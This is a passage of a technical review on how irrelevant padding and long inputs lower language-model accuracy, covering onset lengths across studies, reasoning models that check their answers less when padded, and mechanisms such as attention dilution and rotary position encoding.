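When the definition is applied to accuracy in Dhara and Sheth's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini meets the first condition but narrowly fails the second. It lost 37% of its HotpotQA accuracy between 256 and 512 tokens, then levelled off at 51% of its original score. Most of the loss comes early and further padding adds little, so the pattern is neither a steady decline nor a sudden drop after a long plateau. Llama shows the same pattern on MMLU, where it had lost 21 of an eventual 24 points by 7,500 tokens.

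### When a longer problem is also a harder one

The length at which accuracy appears to start falling can also be an artefact of the task's difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, from October 2026, is the clearest demonstration. Programs in the Prolog programming language consist of facts and rules. For example, the rule "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)." means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X and s holds for X. The model reads a program and decides whether a given statement follows from it. Half of the statements do, so guessing would score 50%.

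The benchmark has 2,400 problems with proof depths from 0 to 22. At depth 0 the model only has to check whether the program contains a certain fact, which is a retrieval task. Deeper proofs need more rules and facts, so the median input grows from 133 tokens to 62,000, and length and depth have a correlation of 0.97. That correlation is so high that the first statistical analysis, which attributed almost everything to length, could not reliably separate their effects.

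To separate them, the researchers wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. This produced 600 problems at six depths, with a median length of 2,604 tokens at each depth. They tested four open models on these problems: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Qwen3.5.

At depth 0, the models averaged 99.1% on the original 133-token programs and 85.5% on the 2,604-token programs, so the longer input lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. With length fixed at 2,604 tokens, accuracy fell another 17.3 points between depth 0 and depth 10, to 68.3%. In the original programs, where length and depth increased together, accuracy fell 29.4 points between the same depths, close to the sum of the two separate drops. The original depth-10 programs were almost as long as the new ones, and the models scored a similar 69.8% on them, which suggests the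 two sets are otherwise comparable.

The 13.6-point loss reflects more than length, because the added text consists of other facts and rules in the same format. Each original program also supports two test statements about different objects, so many of its facts are very similar. Unfinished answers may account for some of the loss too. The Qwen3.5 models often ran out of output tokens before answering, even on original problems with a median length of only 2,500 tokens.

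The study also ran the original problems on stronger models, with all inputs well within their context windows. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and most of the other models scored close to 50% beyond depth 10. These depths don't show at what input length the loss from length alone begins, because the problems also got harder as they got longer.

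Many models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, much as models in FLenQA answered "false" more often on longer inputs. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. A model that rejects every statement still scores 50%, and some of its correct answers will be based on bad reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements at this depth, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries for them named the fact that was actually missing.

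### Onset lengths across studies

For every study in the table, a loss counts once it reaches 5 percentage points. "By" means the loss was present at that length but may have begun earlier. The baselines differ because some studies had no unpadded condition.

| Study and test | Models | Added text | Baseline (tokens) | Onset (tokens) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly retrieval** | | | | | |
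| Liu, number lookup | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neutral text | Unpadded | None by 32,000 | At most 4 |
| Liu, number lookup | Five small models | Rival answers | Similar length, no rival | By 2,048 | 45 to 75 |
| Gao and colleagues, Natural Questions | Qwen3-Next-80B | Repeated sentence | 4,000 | None by 128,000 | 1.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sentence | 4,000 | By 128,000 | 16.5 |
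| Dhara and Sheth, SQuAD | GPT-4.1 | Unrelated passages | 256 | 2,048 | 6.5 |
| Dhara and Sheth, SQuAD | GPT-4.1 mini | Unrelated passages | 256 | None by 2,048 | 2.5 |
| Prolog study, depth 0 | Four open models | Other facts and rules | 133 | By 2,604 | 13.6 |
| **Reasoning or use of the evidence** | | | | | |
| Dhara and Sheth, HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Unrelated passages | 256 | 512 | 17.0 and 18.5 |
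| Levy and colleagues, FLenQA | Five models from 2023 | Irrelevant paragraphs | About 250 | Beyond 500 | 24 by 3,000 |
| Prolog study, depth 4 | Four open models | Other facts and rules | 351 | By 2,604 | 20.5 |
| Du and colleagues, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | Essays | Unpadded | By 7,500 | 21.4 |
| Du and colleagues, GSM8K | GPT-4o | Blank spaces | Unpadded | By 30,000 | 7.0 |
| **No fixed task** | | | | | |
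| Wang and colleagues, reading questions | Qwen2.5-7B | None; different texts at each length | 40% of window | About 55,000 (claimed) | 25 (F1 × 100) |

Retrieval tests alone cover almost the whole range of onset lengths. Accuracy began to fall before the input reached 2,048 tokens when the added text contained rival answers, but had not fallen by 128,000 tokens when the added text was a repeated sentence. An onset length is therefore of little use without a description of the added text. In most reasoning tests the loss began early, but most of these tests also used older or smaller models, and few used truly neutral padding.

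### Near-perfect retrieval at a million tokens

AI laboratories commonly report long-input performance on MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution). In the hardest common version of this test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. This kind of retrieval is much harder than finding a single odd sentence, because the model has to distinguish the correct reply from seven others that answer nearly the same request.

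Scores at the longest lengths rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at one million, according to Buntz. At one million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76%. The Claude models belong to different product lines, and Opus is the larger, so size may explain part of the improvement.

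OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026, almost eliminated the loss. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, reports that it scored 100% on the eight-request test for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs of 512,000 to one million, a drop of 3.7 points. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol dropped 17.7 points, from 91.5% to 73.8%. By the 5-point rule, GPT-6 Astra's loss does not begin between these two ranges, even though the longest inputs nearly fill its window of 1.05 million tokens.

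MRCR keeps the number of competing replies at eight while the rest of the conversation grows, so a falling score means the model has more trouble telling the same replies apart in a longer input. MRCR does not measure the effect of neutral padding, which would probably be smaller. A model that does well on this test should have little trouble finding a single fact in a long, unrelated text. But the answer is already written out in the conversation, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model can reason well from what it finds.

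Tests of comprehension come closer to testing reasoning. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reported that o3 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6% on questions about complex stories of 128,000 tokens. But three months later, every model in Chroma's conversation test did worse with the full history, which was of similar length, than with only the relevant parts. A perfect score on one long-input test evidently doesn't mean that a model, or its whole generation, loses no accuracy at that length.

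Window size is also a poor guide to how well the newest models handle long inputs. The News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, but so did Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 26.3% at that length. Harvey LAB-AA is a more realistic comparison, which requires models to find relevant facts across legal documents and apply them to a detailed assignment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on it. Because the test combines retrieval with legal reasoning and writing, we can't tell from a single pass rate how much either model would gain from a shorter set of documents.

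When reasoning over scattered facts, the leading models of early 2026 still began to lose accuracy at a small fraction of their context windows. On BABILong's two-fact questions, Claude Opus 4.7 lost more than half its accuracy by 32,000 tokens, though the sample was small. GPT-5.5 did far better on BABILong as a whole, but it lost track of long proofs in the Prolog study. GPT-6 Astra is newer than both, but its retrieval scores do not show whether it can also combine facts across a million tokens.

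## What does padding do to models that reason step by step before answering?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. They still lose accuracy on hard problems when a long, irrelevant text comes before the problem. Their reasoning also gets shorter, mostly because they do less checking once they have an answer, but this seems to explain only part of the lost accuracy. On easier questions with less padding, the strongest models lose almost no accuracy.

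### Shakespeare before an olympiad problem

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reasoning Shift*, which Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev published in April 2026. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each complete problem, labelled the plays "Old data" and marked where they ended. The problems were far harder than the school arithmetic that Zhang and colleagues had used in a similar arrangement. They came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

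The five models were gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning. Almost every trace ended within that limit, and the researchers excluded the few that did not, so the limit does not explain the shorter traces. The table shows three models' results on the olympiad problems.

| Model | Accuracy without padding (%) | Accuracy with padding (%) | Trace without padding (tokens) | Trace with padding (tokens) |
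|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |

The reasoning traces shrank by 51%, 43% and 32%, and the model whose trace shrank most also lost the most accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell less, from 82.8% to 80.3%.

Accuracy fell further when the models had to solve two unrelated problems in one reply. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.3% on the first problem and 65.8% on the second, while Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 74.8% to 68.0% on the first and 62.0% on the second. These losses don't measure the effect of padding, because the models had to solve both problems.

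The subject of the padding hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare's plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0%, almost the same as before. Their reasoning traces were only 6% to 7% shorter. In retrieval tests, by contrast, the content of the padding matters a great deal.

The models also showed few signs of being distracted by the plays. Across 500 easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B mentioned the padding in only a handful of traces. In one, it suggested that the problem might come from *Coriolanus*, then rejected the idea. Qwen3.5-27B typically noted early that the plays were irrelevant and continued with the problem.

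Padding lowered accuracy most on harder problems. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which the models mostly solved, accuracy fell only slightly even though the reasoning traces became much shorter. Qwen3.5-27B's traces shrank by 24% and its accuracy fell from 87% to 85%. For gpt-oss-120b, the traces shrank by 33% and accuracy fell from 89% to 88%. This experiment also used less padding, with inputs limited to about 30,000 tokens, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the smaller loss.

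### Less checking after the first answer

To find out which part of the trace shrinks, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer, where a model first states a possible solution. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems easier than the olympiad ones. The table divides the average trace at the first candidate answer.

| Model | Tokens up to the first answer, without and with padding | Tokens after the first answer, without and with padding |
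|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 | 2,624 → 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 | 4,115 → 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 | 1,273 → 589 |

Padding only slightly shortened what the models wrote before reaching a first answer, but it cut what they wrote afterward by 36% to 54%. This later part, which contains expressions of doubt, attempts at other methods and rechecks of the arithmetic, accounts for at least 90% of the shortening in all three models. The researchers sorted the steps of Qwen3-32B's traces by type and found that, with padding, the model was more likely to go straight from stating its final answer to ending the trace (p = 0.0011).

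To rule out the possibility that the model checked less because its earlier reasoning was different, the researchers had it continue the same nearly finished traces with different amounts of padding in the input. The model ended its reasoning 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding and 21% of the time without any.

In one problem, the model had to find how many divisors 196 has. Without padding, it confirmed that the answer was 9 and then wrote that it would check once more. With 128 tokens of padding, it also looked for another way to check. With 16,000 tokens, it wrote that the answer checked out and gave it.

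This result is weaker in other models. When Qwen3.5-27B continued traces it had written without padding, it finished 14.8% of them with Shakespeare in the input and 12.2% without. Gemma 4 31B finished almost the same share with Shakespeare (35.5%) as without (35.0%), even though its checking had shrunk by more than half. The plays must therefore shorten Gemma's traces mainly in some other way, perhaps by reducing how often it expresses doubt earlier on. An unrelated chat history raised Gemma's share of finished traces much more, to 56.8%.

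Padding also made Qwen3-32B more confident. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens of each trace and had the model rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For traces written without padding, it gave the top rating 62.0% of the time when the input contained no padding, 68.0% with 128 tokens of padding and 90.4% with 16,000. The traces were the same in each case, so better reasoning can't explain the higher ratings.

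The model nearly always picked one of the top two ratings, so the change is mostly from "Highly likely" to "Almost certain". On a scale from 0 to 99, the share of top scores rose less, from 85.9% to 90.4%. But the effect appears early, since padding raised the share of top ratings from 38.0% to 57.8% when the model saw only the first half of each trace. A model that is already confident halfway through has less reason to check its answer, though the experiment does not establish that confidence is why it checks less.

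### Attempts to restore the checking

Rodionov and colleagues then tried to make the models check their work more. They took reasoning traces that models had written for olympiad problems with padding in the input, and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." In one version they left the padding in the input, and in the other they removed it before the model continued.

The extra check raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays were left in, and to 71.8% when they were removed, close to its 72.7% on problems without padding. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, going from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, still well short of its 74.5% on problems without padding. Both models also checked for longer when the plays were removed. The extra check might have raised accuracy on unpadded problems too, so some of the gain may not come from undoing the effect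 of padding.

Asking the models in advance for more effort did little to lengthen their traces. The researchers used a prompt written for DeepSeek-V4 to tell the models to be as thorough as possible. It lengthened the traces of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma by about 14% to 15%, but the proportional increase was the same with and without padding, so padding still cut gpt-oss-120b's trace by 51%. The prompt did not lengthen Qwen3.5-27B's traces.

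The prompt's effect on accuracy was less consistent. On padded inputs, the prompt raised Gemma's score by 3.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.7, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.2. Qwen3.5-27B became more accurate while writing slightly less. Changes this small may be partly chance, but they don't suggest that accuracy simply rises with the length of the trace.

Finally, the researchers trained a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, on a tenth of its original training examples. They left about a quarter of these unchanged and put up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the rest, either a passage of Shakespeare or one or more unrelated chat exchanges. They then tested the model on MATH-500 with up to 32,000 tokens of padding.

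The training almost entirely restored the length of the traces. Before it, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the average trace from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. After it, the same padding shortened the average trace only from 2,869 tokens to 2,806. The Shakespeare still lowered accuracy, from 96.1% to 93.8%, after lowering it from 94.5% to 91.4% before the training. With 32,000 tokens of chat history, accuracy fell 5.4 points before the training and 6.3 points after it.

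These differences are tiny. All the accuracy scores match fractions of 128, which suggests that the researchers tested 128 problems. If so, training reduced the accuracy drop from Shakespeare padding by one problem and increased the drop from chat history by one problem. The researchers also trained the model on the same kinds of padding they used in the test, so its reasoning traces might get shorter again with an unfamiliar kind.

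### Do shorter traces cause the errors?

If missing checks cause the errors, removing checks without adding padding should also lower accuracy. Research on making reasoning models cheaper to run provides a rough test. Much of these models' checking looks redundant. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

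Cutting all of that later reasoning lowers accuracy somewhat. In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned until its answer settled, usually after about 540 tokens. It scored 49.4% when it had to reply at that point, compared with 53.2% when it could continue for about 2,400 more tokens. The loss was larger, at 7.1 points, on questions where the settled answer was wrong and further checking can help. But most of the extra tokens were unnecessary. The paper's method, also called VERS, steers a model by editing explanations of its internal activity. It cut the later reasoning by 75%, and accuracy was still 53.0%.

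*Concise-9B* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to reason more briefly. The training cut 51% of the reasoning after the model settled on an answer and 12% of the reasoning before that point. Padding cut 51% and 10% from the same two parts of Qwen3.5-27B's traces, although the two studies define the dividing point differently. But the trained model's accuracy stayed within one point of the original's on most of the test sets it had not trained on.

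So a model can do half as much checking with almost no loss of accuracy. The checks lost to padding may matter more, though, because training can teach a model which checks to skip, while padding may remove useful and useless ones alike.

Comparing long reasoning traces with short ones can't show whether length itself lowers accuracy, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solved 93.3% of MATH-500 problems when its traces were moderately short and 44.4% when they were in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy hardly varied with length. DeepSeek-R1 probably wrote its longest traces on the problems that were hardest for it, and cutting those traces short would not make the problems easier.

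The experiments in *Reasoning Shift* suggest that padding lowers accuracy in two ways. Models lose some accuracy because they skip checks, since adding a check recovered part of the loss even with the plays used as padding still in the input. Padding also makes checking less effective, since the same instruction to check the same traces worked better once the plays were removed. The trained Olmo model's results are consistent with this, because it wrote traces of nearly normal length with padding and still lost accuracy.

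How much each effect contributes seems to depend on the model. With the plays in place, the extra check restored 60% of the tokens missing from Gemma's trace but only 23% of the lost accuracy. In Qwen3.5-27B, it restored 14% of the missing tokens and 10% of the lost accuracy, so that model may simply have needed to check for much longer. Shortening unpadded traces to the length of the padded ones would be a more direct test, because any loss of accuracy would then come only from the missing tokens.

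### Little or no loss on easier questions

*The Illusion of Robustness* found a much smaller effect when it put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With reasoning effort set to high, padding lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.5 points from 90.1%, and its average reasoning trace went from 522 to 516 tokens. GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 points, and its average trace grew from 486 to 536 tokens.

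The study also tested gpt-oss-120b, the model used in the olympiad experiment. At high effort its trace shrank by 20%, from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Its traces on the olympiad problems were about twelve times as long, so it had far more checking to cut there and presumably needed it more. The padding in the olympiad experiment was also more than six times as long, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of padding length from that of problem difficulty.

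Reasoning also made individual answers more stable. The researchers looked at the tenth of questions on which padding lowered a model's accuracy most, and subtracted the drop they would expect from chance. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the average drop on these questions was 26.2 points. Even low reasoning effort reduced it sharply, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce it further. At high effort, GPT-5.4 had mostly stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

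Newer models may also be fairly stable once an input is very long. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of real-world facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at lengths from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. That drop was not statistically significant, but it would matter in practice if it were real, and the test may have had too few questions to confirm it. The comparison also starts at 200,000 tokens, so it can't show any loss that occurs at shorter lengths.

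### Padding that makes traces longer

Text that resembles the question can instead lengthen the trace. Lee and colleagues grouped their distractors by similarity to the question and found that reasoning models wrote more, and answered less accurately, as the similarity increased. The models apparently used the extra tokens to work out whether a similar passage was relevant, which they rarely needed to do with Shakespeare. Longer distractors, however, were associated with slightly shorter outputs.

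The effect on confidence was also reversed. As Lee and colleagues raised the number of hard distractors from zero to ten, the models became less certain of their word choices, as measured by the entropy of their predictions. *Reasoning Shift* used stated ratings instead, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that passages that seem relevant to the question would raise doubts while unrelated plays would not.

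More reasoning did not help with hard distractors. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length, which keeps the difficulty of the questions the same. The longer answers were less accurate in every test with hard distractors, but more accurate in some tests without them, including MuSiQue.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of each reasoning trace was copied word for word from the input, using arithmetic problems surrounded by similar text, 64,000 tokens in all. Traces that copied more were less accurate in all the models tested, and in most of them they were also longer. In two Qwen3.5 models, the worst traces copied so much that most ran out of tokens, and none reached the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse when it copied more, but its traces did not get longer. These are correlations, and harder problems might cause both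 more copying and more errors.

Even when reasoning helps a model find scattered evidence, it may not fully protect it from longer inputs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count between 1 and 20 target items hidden in a text, which is mainly a retrieval task. Reasoning greatly improved the larger counts, but accuracy still fell when the text was also long. The paper suggests a simple model of the loss. If the model finds the items one at a time and misses each with probability γ at a given length, it counts all N correctly with a probability of about

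(1 − γ)ᴺ.

With 20 items, a miss rate of 1% gives an accuracy of about 82%, while a miss rate of 5% gives only 36%.

### Conversations and agents

Rodionov and colleagues deliberately used simple padding and left more realistic settings, such as conversations, to later work. Their results suggest that chat history can shorten reasoning even more than plays do. On the programming problems, an unrelated chat history cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning trace from 22,837 tokens to 6,222 and its accuracy from 87% to 81%.

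*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a far greater loss. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns of a dialogue to about 10% after turn 20, and it fell even when the questions did not get harder. Three models of different sizes showed nearly the same decline. Accuracy stayed high when the models were given a short, verified summary of the dialogue's current state, which suggests that the questions depended on earlier turns. If so, the history contained information the models needed, and any earlier mistakes in it could mislead them, so the fall is little evidence of how irrelevant text affects accuracy.

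For agents, the number of steps seems to matter more than padding. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps with a normal, a padded and a compressed context. The padded agents did worse than the normal ones at every task length, but their success did not decline any faster as tasks grew longer. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the odds of success by about 33% with the padded context and 36% with the normal one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

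## What inside the model could cause the loss?

Padding could lower accuracy in three main ways. It may take attention away from the evidence (dilution), put the evidence at a distance that the model handles badly (position), or disturb a few attention heads that would otherwise support the right answer (interference). Dilution fits the retrieval results well, but it can't explain why accuracy falls when the padding is masked. Position may explain part of that loss, but not why visible neutral text is often harmless at the same distance. Experiments on the attention heads support interference, though its effect seems to stop growing after about 50 tokens.

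### How padding dilutes attention

To turn scores into weights, an attention head raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the evidence is one item with score s, and the padding is N items that each score g lower. The attention share of the evidence is then

eˢ / (eˢ + N eˢ⁻ᵍ) = 1 / (1 + N e⁻ᵍ).

The evidence's share of an attention head's weight depends only on how many other items there are and how far they score below the evidence. The gap in scores matters far more than the number of items. If the gap widens by one point, there can be 2.7 times as many other items with no change in the share.

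Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a score of 9 for the passage that contains the answer, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for easy text such as a repeated sentence. With 100 added documents, H of them hard, the share is

1 / (1 + H e⁻¹ + (100 − H) e⁻⁸).

The evidence keeps 0.97 of the weight with no hard distractors, 0.71 with one, 0.21 with ten, and 0.03 with 100. Evidence that starts with all the weight loses half of it when N e⁻ᵍ reaches 1, which takes about 2,981 easy distractors (e⁸) but only about three hard ones (e¹).

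This could explain why the first few hard distractors do most of the damage. Gao and colleagues write the share as a function of p, the fraction of the padding that is hard:

share(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

Here a is the total weight of the padding relative to the evidence if all the padding were easy, b is the same total if it were all hard, and c covers the question and instructions. Because b is larger than a, the share always falls as p rises. Its second derivative, 2(b − a)² divided by the cube of the denominator, is always positive, so the share falls fastest at the start. In the example, the first ten hard distractors account for 80% of the total fall in attention share. The fall in accuracy was less concentrated, with the first tenth causing 58% of it in the Natural Questions result that Gao and colleagues highlight.

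The scores of 9, 8 and 1 are illustrative, so Gao and colleagues also measured real scores in Llama-3.1-8B. In the 1% to 2% of heads that attend most strongly to the answer passage, that passage scored about 7 to 10 points above easy text and 2 to 3 points above hard distractors. On average, a hard token received about 340 times as much weight as an easy one, so when a tenth of the padding was hard, it received about 97% of the padding's weight.

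With these measured gaps, halving the share would take roughly 7 to 20 hard passages, or at least 1,000 easy ones. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages, so easy text alone should rarely halve it. (The published formula counts the padding in tokens but treats the whole answer passage as one token, which makes the share much too small. The shape of the curve does not depend on this.)

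### Does the gap have to grow with the input?

The formula also implies that no fixed gap is wide enough for every length. For the evidence to keep half of the weight, the gap must be ln N, which is 4.6 points for 100 items and 9.2 for 10,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a similar result for the worst case, in which a constant fraction of the tokens score almost as high as the evidence. The gap must then grow with the logarithm of the input length, or the evidence's weight shrinks towards zero.

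The same paper argues that writing more reasoning does not fix the problem. Each new token can pass on at most as much of the evidence's signal as its attention captured, so extra tokens help only if at least one of them attends to the evidence properly. This fits the finding that more reasoning did not help with hard distractors. However, the proof covers the worst case and does not show how often real inputs resemble it.

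In practice the items in an input have different scores, and a single high one can do most of the damage. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the distractors' scores as random draws from a normal distribution. If the evidence scores t standard deviations above their average, the chance that none of N distractors beats it is

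Φ(t)ᴺ,

where Φ(t) is the chance that one draw falls below t. Evidence three standard deviations above the average stays on top 87% of the time against 100 distractors, but only 26% of the time against 1,000. With a lead of four standard deviations, it stays on top 97% of the time against 1,000.

In this model the lead has to grow at least as fast as the square root of ln N, which is slower than ln N. The two results are compatible because the slower rate is only a minimum. A lead that grows at this rate keeps any single distractor from winning but does not stop many weak ones from adding up. Ghaffari and colleagues also stress that N is the number of distractors whose scores come close to the evidence's score, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens. A long input of one repeated sentence could have an N near zero.

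### Attention share as a predictor

Liu tested whether attention share predicts mistakes. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short input, then measured their average attention share in 126,473 trials of the number-lookup task. In the short inputs, the share was 0.51–0.77, depending on the model. With competing text, it fell to 0.17–0.31.

The logarithm of attention share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss within each model, while the logarithm of input length accounted for 2% to 8%. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the padding ranged from random words to rival answers while the lengths ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much length could affect the loss. But the contrast was still large between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention share accounted for 32% to 33% of the variation in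 two models and length for 2% to 3%.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A threshold like this would explain why neutral text is often harmless, since attention to the evidence can fall to about half its usual level before the model makes more mistakes. Over the whole range, halving the share cut the probability of the correct code to about a fifth on average, whereas a proportional drop would have cut it to half.

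Liu's result is a correlation, because the study did not change the attention share directly to see whether accuracy changed too. A model that has settled on a rival answer would also attend to that rival, so low attention to the evidence could be a result of the mistake rather than its cause. The correlation also depends heavily on rival answers, since attention share accounted for only 2% to 10% of the variation in inputs without them, where the losses were small. Because the task was pure retrieval, these measurements do not show whether dilution explains losses in reasoning.

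Gao and colleagues intervened on attention by dividing the attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9. This widens the gaps between scores and should favour the evidence, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. The result is only weak evidence against dilution, because the change should help very little. In the example with ten hard distractors, it would raise the evidence's share of attention only from 0.21 to 0.23. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work with unscaled scores, so changing them did other damage.

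Dilution is harder to reconcile with the masking results. Masked padding gets no attention weight, so dilution should cause no loss, yet both small models that Du and colleagues tested lost accuracy on all four tasks. Accuracy also fell in FLenQA when the padding consisted of copies of the key paragraphs, even though any weight on those copies still went to the right facts.

### How a model encodes distance

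Masking leaves the position numbers in place, so the way a model uses them could cause the loss. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. An attention head represents the token it is processing as one list of numbers, the query, and each token it might attend to as another, the key. The better the query and key match, the higher the attention score.

RoPE splits each list into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since the query's arrows and the key's arrows both turn, only the difference between their angles affects the score. That difference depends on the distance between the two tokens, m:

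S(m) = Σ Aₙ cos(m ωₙ + φₙ).

For each pair n, Aₙ is the pair's strength, φₙ is the angle between the two arrows at distance zero, and ωₙ is the rate at which that angle changes with distance.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate that with 64 pairs and the settings of Llama 3, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs let a head distinguish neighbouring positions. The slow pairs hardly change over the whole input, so they can carry a stable signal about what a token means.

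With RoPE, padding between the evidence and the question therefore increases m and changes the attention scores between them. Padding in front of both shifts them equally, so m stays the same.

### Distances that models rarely see in training

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, proposed that models handle long distances badly because they get little practice with them. In a training text of L tokens, the number of token pairs at distance i is

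f(i) = L − i.

A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but one pair at distance 2,047. Even if every training text were this long, only about 6% of pairs would be 1,536 or more tokens apart. Many texts are shorter, and in SlimPajama, a widely used training collection, the share of such pairs was below 5%.

An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on texts of up to 4,096. They measured the longest input from which each model could retrieve at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model reached 1,280 tokens, both had trained on about the same number of token pairs that far apart, roughly 100 billion. This suggests that how often a distance between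 tokens occurs in training matters more than the maximum length of the training texts.

A method called STRING changes the position numbers in trained models without further training. It discards distances that were rare in training and reuses more common ones for tokens that are far apart. In a nine-token example, the distances from the last token change from 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, before a small correction that keeps neighbouring tokens distinct. Across seven open models, STRING raised the average score on the four-number test by 18 points. Because only the distances changed, this is good causal evidence that badly trained distances hurt retrieval.

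Du and colleagues also favour this kind of explanation for their masking result, but the lengths do not match well. An and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had serious trouble at distances above 90,000 tokens. Yet the same model had already lost 11.3 points on MMLU with 3,750 masked tokens, more than half of what it lost with 30,000. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens would have had plenty of training at a distance of 3,750. Unless reasoning needs much more training than retrieval, rare distances are unlikely to be the main cause of that loss.

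### Can distance reverse a preference?

A long distance might cause errors even with enough training. Suppose the evidence's score at distance m is 2 + 3 cos(m) and a distractor's score is always 4. At distance 0, the evidence scores higher, 5 to 4. At distance 3, its score falls to about −1, below the distractor's, and at distance 6 it is higher again. Wu and colleagues call this change in ranking, caused by distance alone, semantic reversal. In their illustration, a head looking for a country scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another.

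Longer inputs make reversals more likely because more of the pairs can turn far enough to cause one. A pair that takes 10,000 tokens to make a full turn hardly moves within a 500-token input, but it turns three times within 30,000 tokens, so a signal that was stable in the short input fluctuates in the long one.

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument by proving that as inputs grow, the chance that a head's preference between two tokens flips with position approaches 0.5. The head also stops favouring near tokens over much farther ones. Developers commonly slow the rotation in long-input models by raising a setting called the base. This makes it easier to tell different tokens apart but harder to tell positions apart, and no value of the base preserves both abilities.

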